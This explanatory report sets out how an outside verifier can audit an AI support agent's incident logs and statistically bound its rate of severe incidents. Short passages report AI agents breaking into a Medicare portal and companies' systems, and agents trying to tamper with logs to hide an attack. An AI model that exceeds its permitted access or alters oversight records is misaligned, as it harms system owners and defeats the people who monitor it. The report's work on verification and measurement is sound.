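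The people who classify incidents often work for the developer. The FRC says that the threat to experts' objectivity is always present when the company employs them, and that auditors cannot ordinarily regard them as more objective than other employees. The verifier can ask two outsiders to reclassify an important group of entries without seeing the original grades. If the outsiders often disagree with each other, the definition is too vague. If they agree with each other but not with the developer, the developer's classification is more likely to be the problem. When an AI model grades the incidents, the record should also identify the model's version, because replacing the grader can change the results even when the agent stays the same.

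### Raw logs, version labels and the detail of each entry

Incident logs and cost tables summarise the raw logs, which contain the messages, tool calls and system responses that the software recorded as it worked. The verifier should be able to trace a summary entry to its raw record and find the same time, version and outcome. It is better for the verifier to run the search than to receive an extract, because whoever writes the query for an extract can leave records out by accident.

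Examples the developer picked cannot be treated as representative of the rest. Under *AS 1105*, auditors may deliberately examine unusual or risky items, but they cannot project the results to the whole population. The itemised costs in the invented record have this problem, since nobody has yet shown how the developer picked the 10,000 tasks. If it used a random number generator on the full list, the average is evidence about the other 390,000 tasks. If it took the first 10,000 that its cost software could process, the average may describe only simple tasks.

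A version label on every entry lets the verifier separate the two versions in the hypothetical window. The release date alone might not be enough, because developers sometimes move customers to a new version gradually, and both could have been running on day 15. The label should identify the whole version, not just the model, and the verifier should compare it with the release records.

Entries also need to distinguish types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what an assessor can conclude from a log that counts failures but omits their type. It considers a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly (a false positive) or miss a danger (a false negative). The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference,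 which gives the lowest confidence consistent with the data and a few stated prior beliefs.

The study is mathematical and uses no new driving data. Its four theorems cover logs with and without failure types, each under a weaker and a stronger prior belief. The weaker belief is that the overall failure probability cannot fall below a tiny floor. The stronger belief is that each type of failure has its own floor. In the worked example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails no more than about 1.1 times in 10 billion decisions, and assumes that neither type of failure has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the failure probability is under a chosen limit.

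As long as the monitor never fails, all four theorems require the same number of failure-free decisions, whether or not the log records failure types. But if the monitor fails once after about 900 billion decisions, an assessor who knows the failure's type and holds the stronger belief needs roughly 10 trillion more failure-free decisions to return to 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as when the log omits the type. An assessor who knows the type but holds only the weaker belief drops to zero confidence, and no number of later failure-free decisions restores it.

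A more detailed log can support less confidence because the method always assumes the worst case that the stated beliefs allow. If the failure was a missed danger, the worst case is that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way, so this monitor is probably a bad one. A calculation that uses only the total number of failures leaves out this possibility, so its answer is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad show that when the log doesn't record the types of failure, an assessor can stay on the safe side by calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. For two failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

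The thousandfold gap depends on beliefs chosen for illustration and shouldn't be applied to a support agent. The study also covers only missing types, not wrong labels or uncertain counts. But for the invented buyer, it suggests that the developer needs to start recording the types of severe incidents before one occurs. With none on record, the missing types make no difference to the buyer yet. If one occurs during the claim period, the buyer will want to know whether the agent leaked data or paid the wrong person.

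Salako and Muhammad would ideally have each decision logged with the software version, the operating conditions, and the inputs a reviewer needs to judge it later. They also point out that it is difficult to judge whether a safeguard was right to act. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so a reviewer has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. The privacy check in the invented example is easier to review if the developer keeps the replies the check held back, because a reviewer can read each one to see whether it contained another customer's data.

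### Incidents that reach the log late

The *detection share* is the fraction of real incidents in the window that appear in the record when the developer supplies it. If the share is low, the true incident rate could be much higher than the recorded rate. Reporting delays alone can make the share low, even if every incident is eventually recorded.

Suppose incidents occur evenly over 28 days and reporting delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. In such a distribution short delays are the most common, but some are very long. If the developer closes the log at the end of day 28, an incident from the very start of the window has had 28 days to reach it, and the probability that it has done so is 1 − e^(−28/30), or 61%. For an incident in the middle of the window the probability is 37%, and for one that happened a day before closing it is 3%. The average over the whole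 window is:

detection share = 1 − (30/28) × (1 − e^(−28/30)) ≈ 35%

An honestly kept log would be missing about two-thirds of the incidents. If the developer waited 30 days after the window before supplying the log, it would include 76% of the incidents, and after 60 days it would include 91%.

Delay also distorts comparisons between versions. In the invented example, the log would hold about 50% of the older version's incidents from days 1 to 14 but only 20% of the newer version's from days 15 to 28. If the versions were equally unsafe, the older one would appear to have two and a half times as many incidents, and a developer could sincerely present the difference as an improvement.

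The delays in the log understate the real ones, because a log closed on day 28 cannot contain a delay longer than 28 days. Under the same assumptions, the average delay among logged incidents would be about 8 days, although the true mean is 30. A verifier should ask for the date each incident happened and the date it was recorded. The verifier can then compare the log at closing with a copy updated some weeks later to see how many incidents were added in between. Insurers have long dealt with the same problem, since customers can make claims months after an accident.

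Some incidents in 2026 took much longer than 30 days to become known. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the Australian government early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's security staff noticed the message the next day.

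Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had the incident on record, so an internal log for June that was closed at the end of the month would probably not have included it. Another 29 days or more passed before the government heard of it. The first delay affects the developer's own records, while an outsider who relies on disclosures has to allow for both. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the date as June 18, following the Australian prime minister. Time zones probably explain the difference, but if an incident happened on the last night of a window, a difference like this could determine whether the incident belongs in the log.

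Other developers had similar delays. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed breaches that dated back to April. Google confirmed in September that its model Gemini had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on the Ukrainian-language news site bzh.life. These cases cannot provide an average delay for support agents, because the agents involved were doing unusual work and the cases include only incidents that eventually came out. But they suggest that a mean delay of 30 days is a fairly mild assumption for incidents that customers are unlikely to complain about.

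### Estimating the detection share

A tester can estimate the share of incidents that reach the log by planting some and counting how many appear. For example, the tester could set up two false customer accounts, arrange for the invented agent to send one customer's data to the other, and check whether the developer's monitoring detects it. If 40 of 50 planted incidents appear in the log, the estimated detection share is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. The tester has to allow enough time for late reports before counting.

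The estimate applies to real incidents only if the planted ones are equally hard to notice. Testers tend to plant failures they can think of, which are often the ones developers already monitor for. Staff may recognise the false accounts and pay them more attention. Planted incidents are also a poor test of whether complaints reveal failures, because a tester posing as a customer knows something went wrong, whereas a real customer might never find out that a stranger received their address.

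Another approach compares two independent ways of finding incidents. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by catching and marking some animals and then seeing how many marked ones turn up in another catch. Suppose customer complaints reveal 30 privacy incidents of all grades, an automatic scan of the conversations reveals 40, and 12 appear in both. The scan found 40 incidents, and complaints had caught 12 of them, or 30%. If complaints catch 30% of all incidents, the 30 that they caught imply a total of:

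30 × 40 / 12 = 100 incidents

Together the two sources found 58 different incidents, so the detection share would be 58%.

This works only if being caught by one source makes an incident no more likely to be caught by the other. Obvious failures tend to show up in both sources and subtle ones in neither. Suppose there are 200 incidents, half obvious and half subtle, and each source independently catches 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, each source finds 90 incidents, with 65 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 125 and a detection share of 92%, when the true share is 57.5%. This error makes the developer's record look better than it is. A verifier can reduce the error by estimating obvious and subtle incidents separately, but the estimates will still leave out incidents that neither source can detect.

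The log contains no severe incidents, so there is no overlap from which to calculate an answer to the buyer's main question. The verifier would have to use minor incidents instead, and those may go unreported far more often than severe ones, or less often if the most damaging leaks are also the hardest to notice. Planted severe incidents are probably the better method here, despite their limits.

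### Looking for what the developer left out

A verifier can draw random tasks from the complete raw log, read them, and check whether any failures are missing from the incident log. The verifier should draw the tasks itself, and only after the developer has handed over or locked the full list. This is a good way to discover that a developer routinely ignores a common type of failure, but it rarely finds an unrecorded severe incident. If the invented window contained four of these, a random sample of 1,000 tasks would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them.

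Searching everything makes more sense for rare failures. *AS 1105* allows auditors to examine all items when they can automate the procedure effectively. A program could compare the personal data in all 400,000 replies with the account of the customer who received them. It would miss some leaks, such as a paraphrased medical detail, but the verifier could estimate how many by running it on replies with known leaks.

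Employees may know about incidents that were never logged, or about disagreements over whether an incident was severe. A verifier can ask for private interviews with them, a reporting channel that managers do not control, and contractual protection against retaliation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing internal audit function whose auditors would report to the developer's board and could have access to staff, incident records and technical logs. They could also check whether the logging captures the relevant interactions in live operation. An in-house team would raise fewer concerns about confidential data than outsiders would, but more about independence, so Gomez and colleagues favour teams that combine the two, led by an internal chief auditor.

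Staff reports are most useful when they reveal something specific that the verifier can look up. Silence is weak evidence, because employees may not know of an incident, may not trust that they will be protected, or may see no reason to speak. But a refusal to answer can matter. The FRC counts management's refusal to confirm something in writing as audit evidence. If the developer will not let employees speak privately, the verifier should say so in the finding.

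Tamper-evident logs make later changes visible. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry and includes it in the next one. If anyone edits or deletes an old entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches. A developer could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should send the latest hash to the verifier every day. The verifier can check months later that the supplied log is the one that existed at the time, without having seen its contents earlier.

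Hashes can reveal later changes to a log, but not incidents that were never recorded or entries that were false when written. The agents should also have no access to the logging system, given that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face attack. For the invented developer, a tamper-evident record of every raw conversation would be much more useful than one of the incident log alone, because people who disagreed about what counted as an incident could go back to the same conversations to settle it.

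A determined developer could still defeat many of these checks, for example by running some of the agent's work on a separate system the verifier doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest of their proposed assurance levels, which they consider not yet feasible. Comparing the developer's numbers with payments, bills and clients' own records makes such work harder to hide, because the developer would have to falsify several sets of records that other people keep.

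## What a count of incidents says about an unchanged system

After checking the record, a verifier can calculate which claims the count of incidents supports. The standard calculation assumes that the system and its use stay exactly the same from the start of the window to the end of the claim period. This is seldom true of AI systems, but it is the best case for the developer, so a claim that fails under this assumption needs other evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the assumption in a similar way. Strigini concedes that it is normally wrong, but thinks that checking the best case helps people see how overoptimistic a claim is.

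### The bound from a clean log

A log without incidents is compatible with a range of incident rates. The *upper bound* is the highest rate compatible with the data at a stated confidence level.

Suppose every task has the same small probability λ of a severe incident, and incidents occur independently of each other. The number of incidents in n tasks then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, with an average of λn. The probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

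e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n

Rounding 2.996 to 3 gives the *rule of three*: after a clean record, the 95% upper bound is 3 divided by the exposure.

In the invented example, the log has no severe incidents in 400,000 tasks. The bound is 2.996 / 400,000, or about 1 in 133,000 tasks, which meets the buyer's limit of 1 in 100,000. About 300,000 tasks without a severe incident would have been enough to meet that limit.

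*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table based on the same arithmetic from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. For the highest safety level, the table lists 300,000 failure-free demands (occasions when the system has to act) at 95% confidence and 460,000 at 99%. The hypothetical record would pass at 95% but fail at 99%, where the bound is about 1 in 87,000. A verifier should therefore choose the confidence level before seeing the count.

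*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability also requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand.

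Even if the record supports the claim, the agent could still cause a lot of harm. At the same pace, the hypothetical agent would handle about 5.2 million tasks in the next year. A rate of 1 in 133,000 would produce about 39 severe incidents, or three every four weeks, and the buyer's limit would permit 52. A buyer who could accept only one a year would need a limit of 1 in 5.2 million. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence would take about 15.6 million tasks without a severe incident, or three years of use.

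### When the log does contain incidents

The same reasoning works for any number of incidents. The *exact interval* contains the rates compatible with the count at a stated confidence level. For a 95% interval, the upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many incidents or fewer, and the lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more. Software can compute both ends from the Poisson distribution. If only the upper end matters, as it does for the buyer, the verifier can use the full 5% for that end and get a slightly lower upper bound.

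For the invented example, the results would be:

| Severe incidents in 400,000 tasks | Observed rate per 100,000 | 95% interval per 100,000 | 95% upper bound per 100,000 | Tasks needed to meet the limit with this count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.92 | 0.75 (1 in 133,000) | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 to 1.39 | 1.19 (1 in 84,000) | 474,000 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.06 to 1.81 | 1.57 (1 in 64,000) | 630,000 |
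| 4 | 1.00 | 0.27 to 2.56 | 2.29 (1 in 44,000) | 915,000 |

A single severe incident would make the buyer's claim fail, even though the observed rate would be only a quarter of the limit. The classification of one borderline entry can therefore decide whether the claim fails.

For larger counts, researchers often approximate the interval as the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. This is useless for a log with no incidents, where it gives zero plus or minus zero. In *Driving to Safety*, a report on driverless cars for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock suggest using the exact interval when there are fewer than 30 events. They also calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. An agent at the buyer's limit would take 9.6 million tasks, or nearly two years of use, to produce that many.

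### When the log misses incidents

These bounds hold only if the log contains every incident. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues) includes an example in which 4,602 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. This result holds only if the testers recognise every failure and each kind of demand is as likely in the tests as in real use.

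If the log misses some incidents, the detection share, d, enters the formula directly. Suppose each incident has the same probability d of reaching the log, independently of the others. The average number of recorded incidents is then dλn instead of λn, so the bound from a clean log becomes:

upper bound = 2.996 / (d × n)

Missing 65% of incidents therefore has the same effect as losing 65% of the exposure. In the earlier calculation, a mean reporting delay of 30 days gave a detection share of 35% for a log closed on day 28. At that share, the 400,000 hypothetical tasks count as 140,000, and the bound rises to about 1 in 47,000. The log is unchanged, but the buyer's claim now fails because the bound is about twice the claimed rate.

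The claim holds only if the detection share is at least 75%. If the developer supplied the log 30 days after the window ended, the share would be about 76%, which is barely enough.

The detection share is an estimate, so the bound depends on which value the verifier uses. In the earlier example with planted incidents, the estimated share was 80%, which would put the bound at 1 in 107,000, and the claim would pass. At 66%, the lower end of the 95% interval, the bound would be 1 in 88,000 and the claim would fail. A careful verifier would use the lower end. The combined confidence would then be at least 92.5%, because there is up to a 2.5% chance that the lower end overestimates the share and up to a 5% chance that the log was clean by luck.

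### The chance of another clean year

The buyer might also ask how likely the agent is to get through the next 12 months without a severe incident. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this kind of question with Bayesian statistics. Their method starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what an observer believes about the failure rate before seeing the data. The observer then uses the data to update those beliefs.

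For an observer with no prior information, the derivation has three steps:

1. The observer begins by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible.
2. A system with rate λ has a probability e^(−λt₀) of running for a time t₀ without failure. After such a run, high rates become less plausible, and the distribution of λ becomes t₀e^(−λt₀).
3. A system with rate λ has a probability e^(−λt) of surviving a further time t. Averaging this over the new distribution gives:

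∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t), with the integral running from zero to infinity

After 28 clean days, meaning days without an incident, the hypothetical agent has a 28 / 393, or about 7%, chance of another 365. The chance of another 28 clean days is 50%. The observer could be 90% confident of only about three more clean days, and would need to see nine clean years to be 90% confident that the tenth would be clean.

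The 7% is consistent with the earlier finding that the agent meets the buyer's limit. Under the same prior, the rate has a 98% probability of being below 1 in 100,000, and the average estimate of the rate is 1 in 400,000. That average implies 13 severe incidents in the next year, which is well below the 52 the limit allows but also well above zero.

The result depends heavily on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini also give a more general formula:

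chance of surviving a further time t = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

Loosely, a and b act like an imaginary earlier record with a failures in a time b. Treating every rate as equally plausible means setting a = 1 and b = 0, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is rather unrealistic. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for someone with little information, sets a = 0.5 and b = 0. Using it would raise the invented agent's chance of a clean year from 7% to 27%. Anyone who quotes either figure should name the prior behind it, though neither figure should reassure a buyer who needs a clean year.

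### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini considered much stricter requirements than the buyer's. One common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. With no prior information, an observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, before giving the system even odds of running for another billion without failure.

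A short test can look sufficient when nearly all the confidence comes from a strong prior. In one example, an observer wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failure, and tests it for 1,000 hours without seeing one. Under one prior that gives 50% confidence after this test, the observer was already 46% confident before it, so the test added only four percentage points.

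Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the need for long periods of testing. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures of a command and control system whose developers removed faults during testing. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system could then run between failures. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

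Kalra and Paddock applied the same kind of reasoning to road safety. In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a rate no higher than this, they would have to drive n miles without a fatality, where:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

By the rule of three, dividing 3 by the human fatality rate gives the distance that self-driving cars would have to cover without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The distance is about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015. Fleets have grown since then, but a later study of Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles,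 according to The Drive, still less than a fifth of the distance needed.

Kalra and Paddock also found that estimating a fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for their fleet. Jones calls the 400 years "just silly", because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. That fleet would cover the 275 million miles in less than six months. He is right that the time depends on the size of the fleet. But a fleet that large would probably consist of cars that customers were already using, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before release. AI developers face the same difficulty, because deploying a system quickly produces enough use to measure rare failures but exposes users to those failures.

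More frequent failures are much easier to study. People in the US reported 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a fleet's crash rate is no higher. Reports of human crashes are incomplete too, and Kalra and Paddock estimate the true figure at 382. A comparison therefore depends on the share of crashes detected for both the fleet and human drivers. If a driverless fleet records every crash but people report only half of theirs, the fleet's crash rate relative to human drivers will look about twice as high as it is.

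There is no fixed limit to the reliability that testing can show, because the amount of feasible testing varies from system to system. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short article looking back on their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to being credited with limits such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They add that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so it now matters more whether the test setup is realistic and detects failures.

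### Related tasks and clustered incidents

The Poisson calculation treats the 400,000 tasks as independent chances for something to go wrong. But one customer's tasks may all depend on the same misread account, and a faulty help article could lead an agent to make the same mistake with many customers in one morning.

If incidents come in bursts, the basic calculation gives an upper bound on the rate of bursts. For the invented agent, that bound is about one burst in 133,000 tasks. If bursts contained five incidents on average, the bound on incidents would be about one incident in 27,000 tasks.

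Survey statisticians often correct for related observations with a *design effect*, the factor by which correlation reduces the effective amount of data. For groups of equal size it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between two tasks in the same group. For rare incidents, ρ is roughly the probability that a second task in the group fails given that the first did. Suppose the hypothetical 400,000 tasks came from 40,000 conversations of 10 tasks each, and ρ was 0.1. The design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the record would be equivalent to about 211,000 independent tasks. The bound would rise to about 1 in 70,000, and the record would no longer support the buyer's claim.

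This correction is only a rough guide when the log is clean, partly because a log without incidents doesn't show how incidents cluster. The verifier has to take ρ from minor incidents or other systems, where it may be different. The design effect also describes how correlation affects the precision of an average, whereas the chance of a clean log depends on how many conversations contain at least one incident, which can be quite different for the same correlation.

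For example, suppose a tenth of the incidents occur in conversations where all ten tasks fail, and the rest occur alone. Then ρ is 0.1, and the correct bound is about 1 in 121,000. If instead nine-tenths of the incidents come in pairs, ρ is still 0.1, but the correct bound is about 1 in 73,000. The claim would pass in the first case and fail in the second, though the design effect is 1.9 in both.

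Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study an assessor who is initially 75% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands, and who wants to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. Because the assessor suspects that the tests may be correlated, the lowest confidence the assessor can justify rises at first and then falls as tests without failures accumulate.

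Confidence in a system can fall during a very long clean run because reliability is not the only possible explanation for the run. The tests may all be easy, or the testers may be missing failures. An assessor who gives these possibilities some weight at the start will find them more plausible as the run continues. Occasional isolated failures can then increase confidence, because they show that the tests can reveal a problem. For the same reason, a buyer should be more comfortable with a log of many minor incidents than with an empty one.

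### Whether software has a failure rate

Some engineers reject the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor argue that software lacks the constant failure probability that these formulas require. One of their examples is a program that counts its own runs and fails when the counter reaches its maximum. It could work 65,535 times and then be certain to fail on the next. Another program might mishandle February 29. If started on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure before failing in 2020.

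Bishop and colleagues give the usual argument that a program can have a failure probability even if it always fails on a certain input, because nobody knows in advance which input that is or when a customer will send it. This argument is convincing if the inputs that trigger failures arrive more or less at random. It does not work for faults tied to a date or to the system's age, so a verifier should look for those separately. Many AI systems also choose their outputs partly at random, which makes a failure probability more natural for them than for ordinary code.

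Daniels and Tudor also point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour is different from running one copy for a million hours. Similarly, if the invented agent's 400,000 tasks all came from short conversations, they would be poor evidence about conversations that last all day, however large the total.

### Seasons and repeated looks

A short window can miss whole types of use. Suppose 10% of the invented agent's tasks in the next year are holiday gift returns, and the window contained none. The clean log gives no bound on the incident rate for gift returns. If the other 90% of tasks had incidents at the bound of 1 in 133,000, the rate for gift returns would have to stay below about 1 in 31,000 for the year's overall rate to meet the buyer's limit. The buyer would need separate evidence for that, such as records from the previous December or tests with simulated gift returns.

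The calculation is also valid only if the verifier decided in advance how many tasks to examine. A verifier who keeps checking and stops when the results look favourable will approve too many unsafe systems. Daniels and Tudor maintain that the count has to start again from zero after a failure, but this rule can make the test less strict.

Suppose the hypothetical agent has an incident rate exactly at the buyer's limit, so it should not pass. A single check of 300,000 tasks would wrongly pass it 5% of the time. But if the verifier restarts the count after every incident and approves the agent as soon as it completes 300,000 clean tasks in a row, the agent has about a 95% chance of passing at some point in the year, because each restart discards the evidence against it. Restarting makes sense only when the developer has changed the system. Otherwise, the verifier should calculate the exact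 interval from all the tasks and incidents.

If the buyer wants to look more than once, the simplest approach is to plan the looks and divide the 5% between them. With four looks, each would use 98.75% confidence, and the number in the clean-log formula would rise from 2.996 to 4.38. The agent would then need 438,000 clean tasks to pass, more than the 400,000 on record. Other methods adjust similarly for continuous monitoring.

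### What design evidence can add

These calculations ignore how the developer built the system. Zhao and colleagues think this is too pessimistic when there are good reasons to expect a safe design, and they use conservative Bayesian inference to take such reasons into account. The assessor states only the probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an ambitious goal ε. After n clean miles or tasks, the lowest confidence the assessor can justify in a rate below a limit p is very nearly:

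θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

This formula is based on the worst case, where a good system only just reaches the goal and a bad one only just exceeds the limit, so they are as hard to tell apart as possible.

For the road-safety example, Zhao and colleagues set a goal of a fatality rate one hundredth that of human drivers. Without a prior, it takes 275 million fatality-free miles to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs only 69 million, but one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million, so a prior can lengthen the test as well as shorten it. No number of fatality-free miles can justify a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

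The method gives less favourable results after an incident. After one fatality, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about 4 fatalities per billion miles, while someone who began by treating all rates as equally plausible needs 1.15 billion.

The buyer in the invented example could set a goal of 1 severe incident in 10 million tasks, a hundred times better than the limit. With 400,000 clean tasks and a complete log, the buyer would need to be at least 27% confident beforehand that the agent met this goal to reach 95% confidence in the limit. If the log recorded only 35% of severe incidents, the buyer would need to be at least 83% confident beforehand, so the conclusion would depend much more on the buyer's prior belief.

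Such a number is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues would base it on simple safety systems that can stop a dangerous action without relying on machine learning, and on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be safe after long use. Bishop and colleagues think an expert can more comfortably argue that a simple, formally verified system may have no faults than that a complex system with faults will almost never fail. The number also has to come from evidence other than the incident log, or the buyer would count the log twice.

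Good development practice is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was little hard evidence of how much recommended practices improve the chances of success, and that engineers did not record how often a property they had "proved" turned out to be false. In their 1993 paper, they consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. With no other information, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. That would be enough for the invented buyer, but only if the ten earlier agents resembled this one and each had demonstrably met the goal. Showing that even one agent has fewer than 1 severe incident in 10 million tasks takes about 30 million tasks without a severe incident, or nearly six years at the invented pace.

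A specific safeguard is easier to argue for. Suppose ordinary code in the invented developer's order database releases only the records of the customer who has logged in. A verifier could inspect and test that code, and would then have good reason to expect few leaks of other customers' data, whatever the model does. A general statement that the developer trained the agent carefully would not justify the same confidence. But the database code would give the buyer no reason to expect few improper refunds, so each type of severe incident would need its own argument.

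A second safeguard can also reduce the reliability that has to be demonstrated for the main system. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the software that shuts down the reactor was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Extensive testing after licensing supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

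## From test results to behaviour in wider use

The bounds calculated from the incident log apply to real use. Because testers choose their own inputs, a failure rate from a test is not a failure rate in use. In the earlier hypothetical refund test, the support agent paid out on 20 of 1,000 attempts to trick it, or 2%. The verifier also has to know how often customers try such tricks:

failures per task = (share of tasks with an attempt) × (failure rate per attempt)

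If 1 task in 10,000 contains an attempt, the agent makes one improper refund in 500,000 tasks. If 1 task in 1,000 contains an attempt, the agent makes one improper refund in 50,000 tasks, which is twice the buyer's limit if the buyer counts such refunds as severe. The share of tasks that contain an attempt depends on the operational profile, and testing cannot reveal it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares results on OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts with rates in ordinary use of ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in response to 6.7% of the difficult prompts, but in only 0.11% of its replies to ordinary users. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate on difficult prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in ordinary use rose from 0.053% to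 0.089%.

Even a test with realistic inputs may be too small to rule out rare failures. If 1,000 representative queries produce no failures, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Researchers have tried to learn more from such tests by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure.

### Forecasting the worst query among many

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a certain behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A tester who asks each query once learns only whether it caused a failure that time. Elicitation probabilities also reveal which queries nearly did. The method, by a team mainly from Anthropic, has four steps:

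1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by asking it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the queries scored at least that high. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score.
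4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n. The score at that point, converted back into a probability, is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns as samples grow. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of queries scoring above a threshold shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises.

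Suppose that in a test, 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 multiplies the exponent by three-quarters, from −4 to −3. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase multiplies it by three-quarters again. The highest probability should then be about 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, among 10,000 queries and about 10^(−1.69), or 2%, among 100,000.

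The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen danger level. It also helps to estimate the chance that at least one of n queries, each asked once, produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. They wrote 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and had another model generate 100,000 queries for each that tried to draw out the answer. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer.

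They compared their method with a simpler one, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. Converted from logarithms into factors, the average errors were:

| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 times too high or low | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a danger level | 6 times | 4,500 times |
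| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 times | 330 times |

The bell curve does worse because ordinary queries determine most of its shape, although the danger comes from unusual ones. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the other method. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error in the highest probability from a factor of about 100 to about 20.

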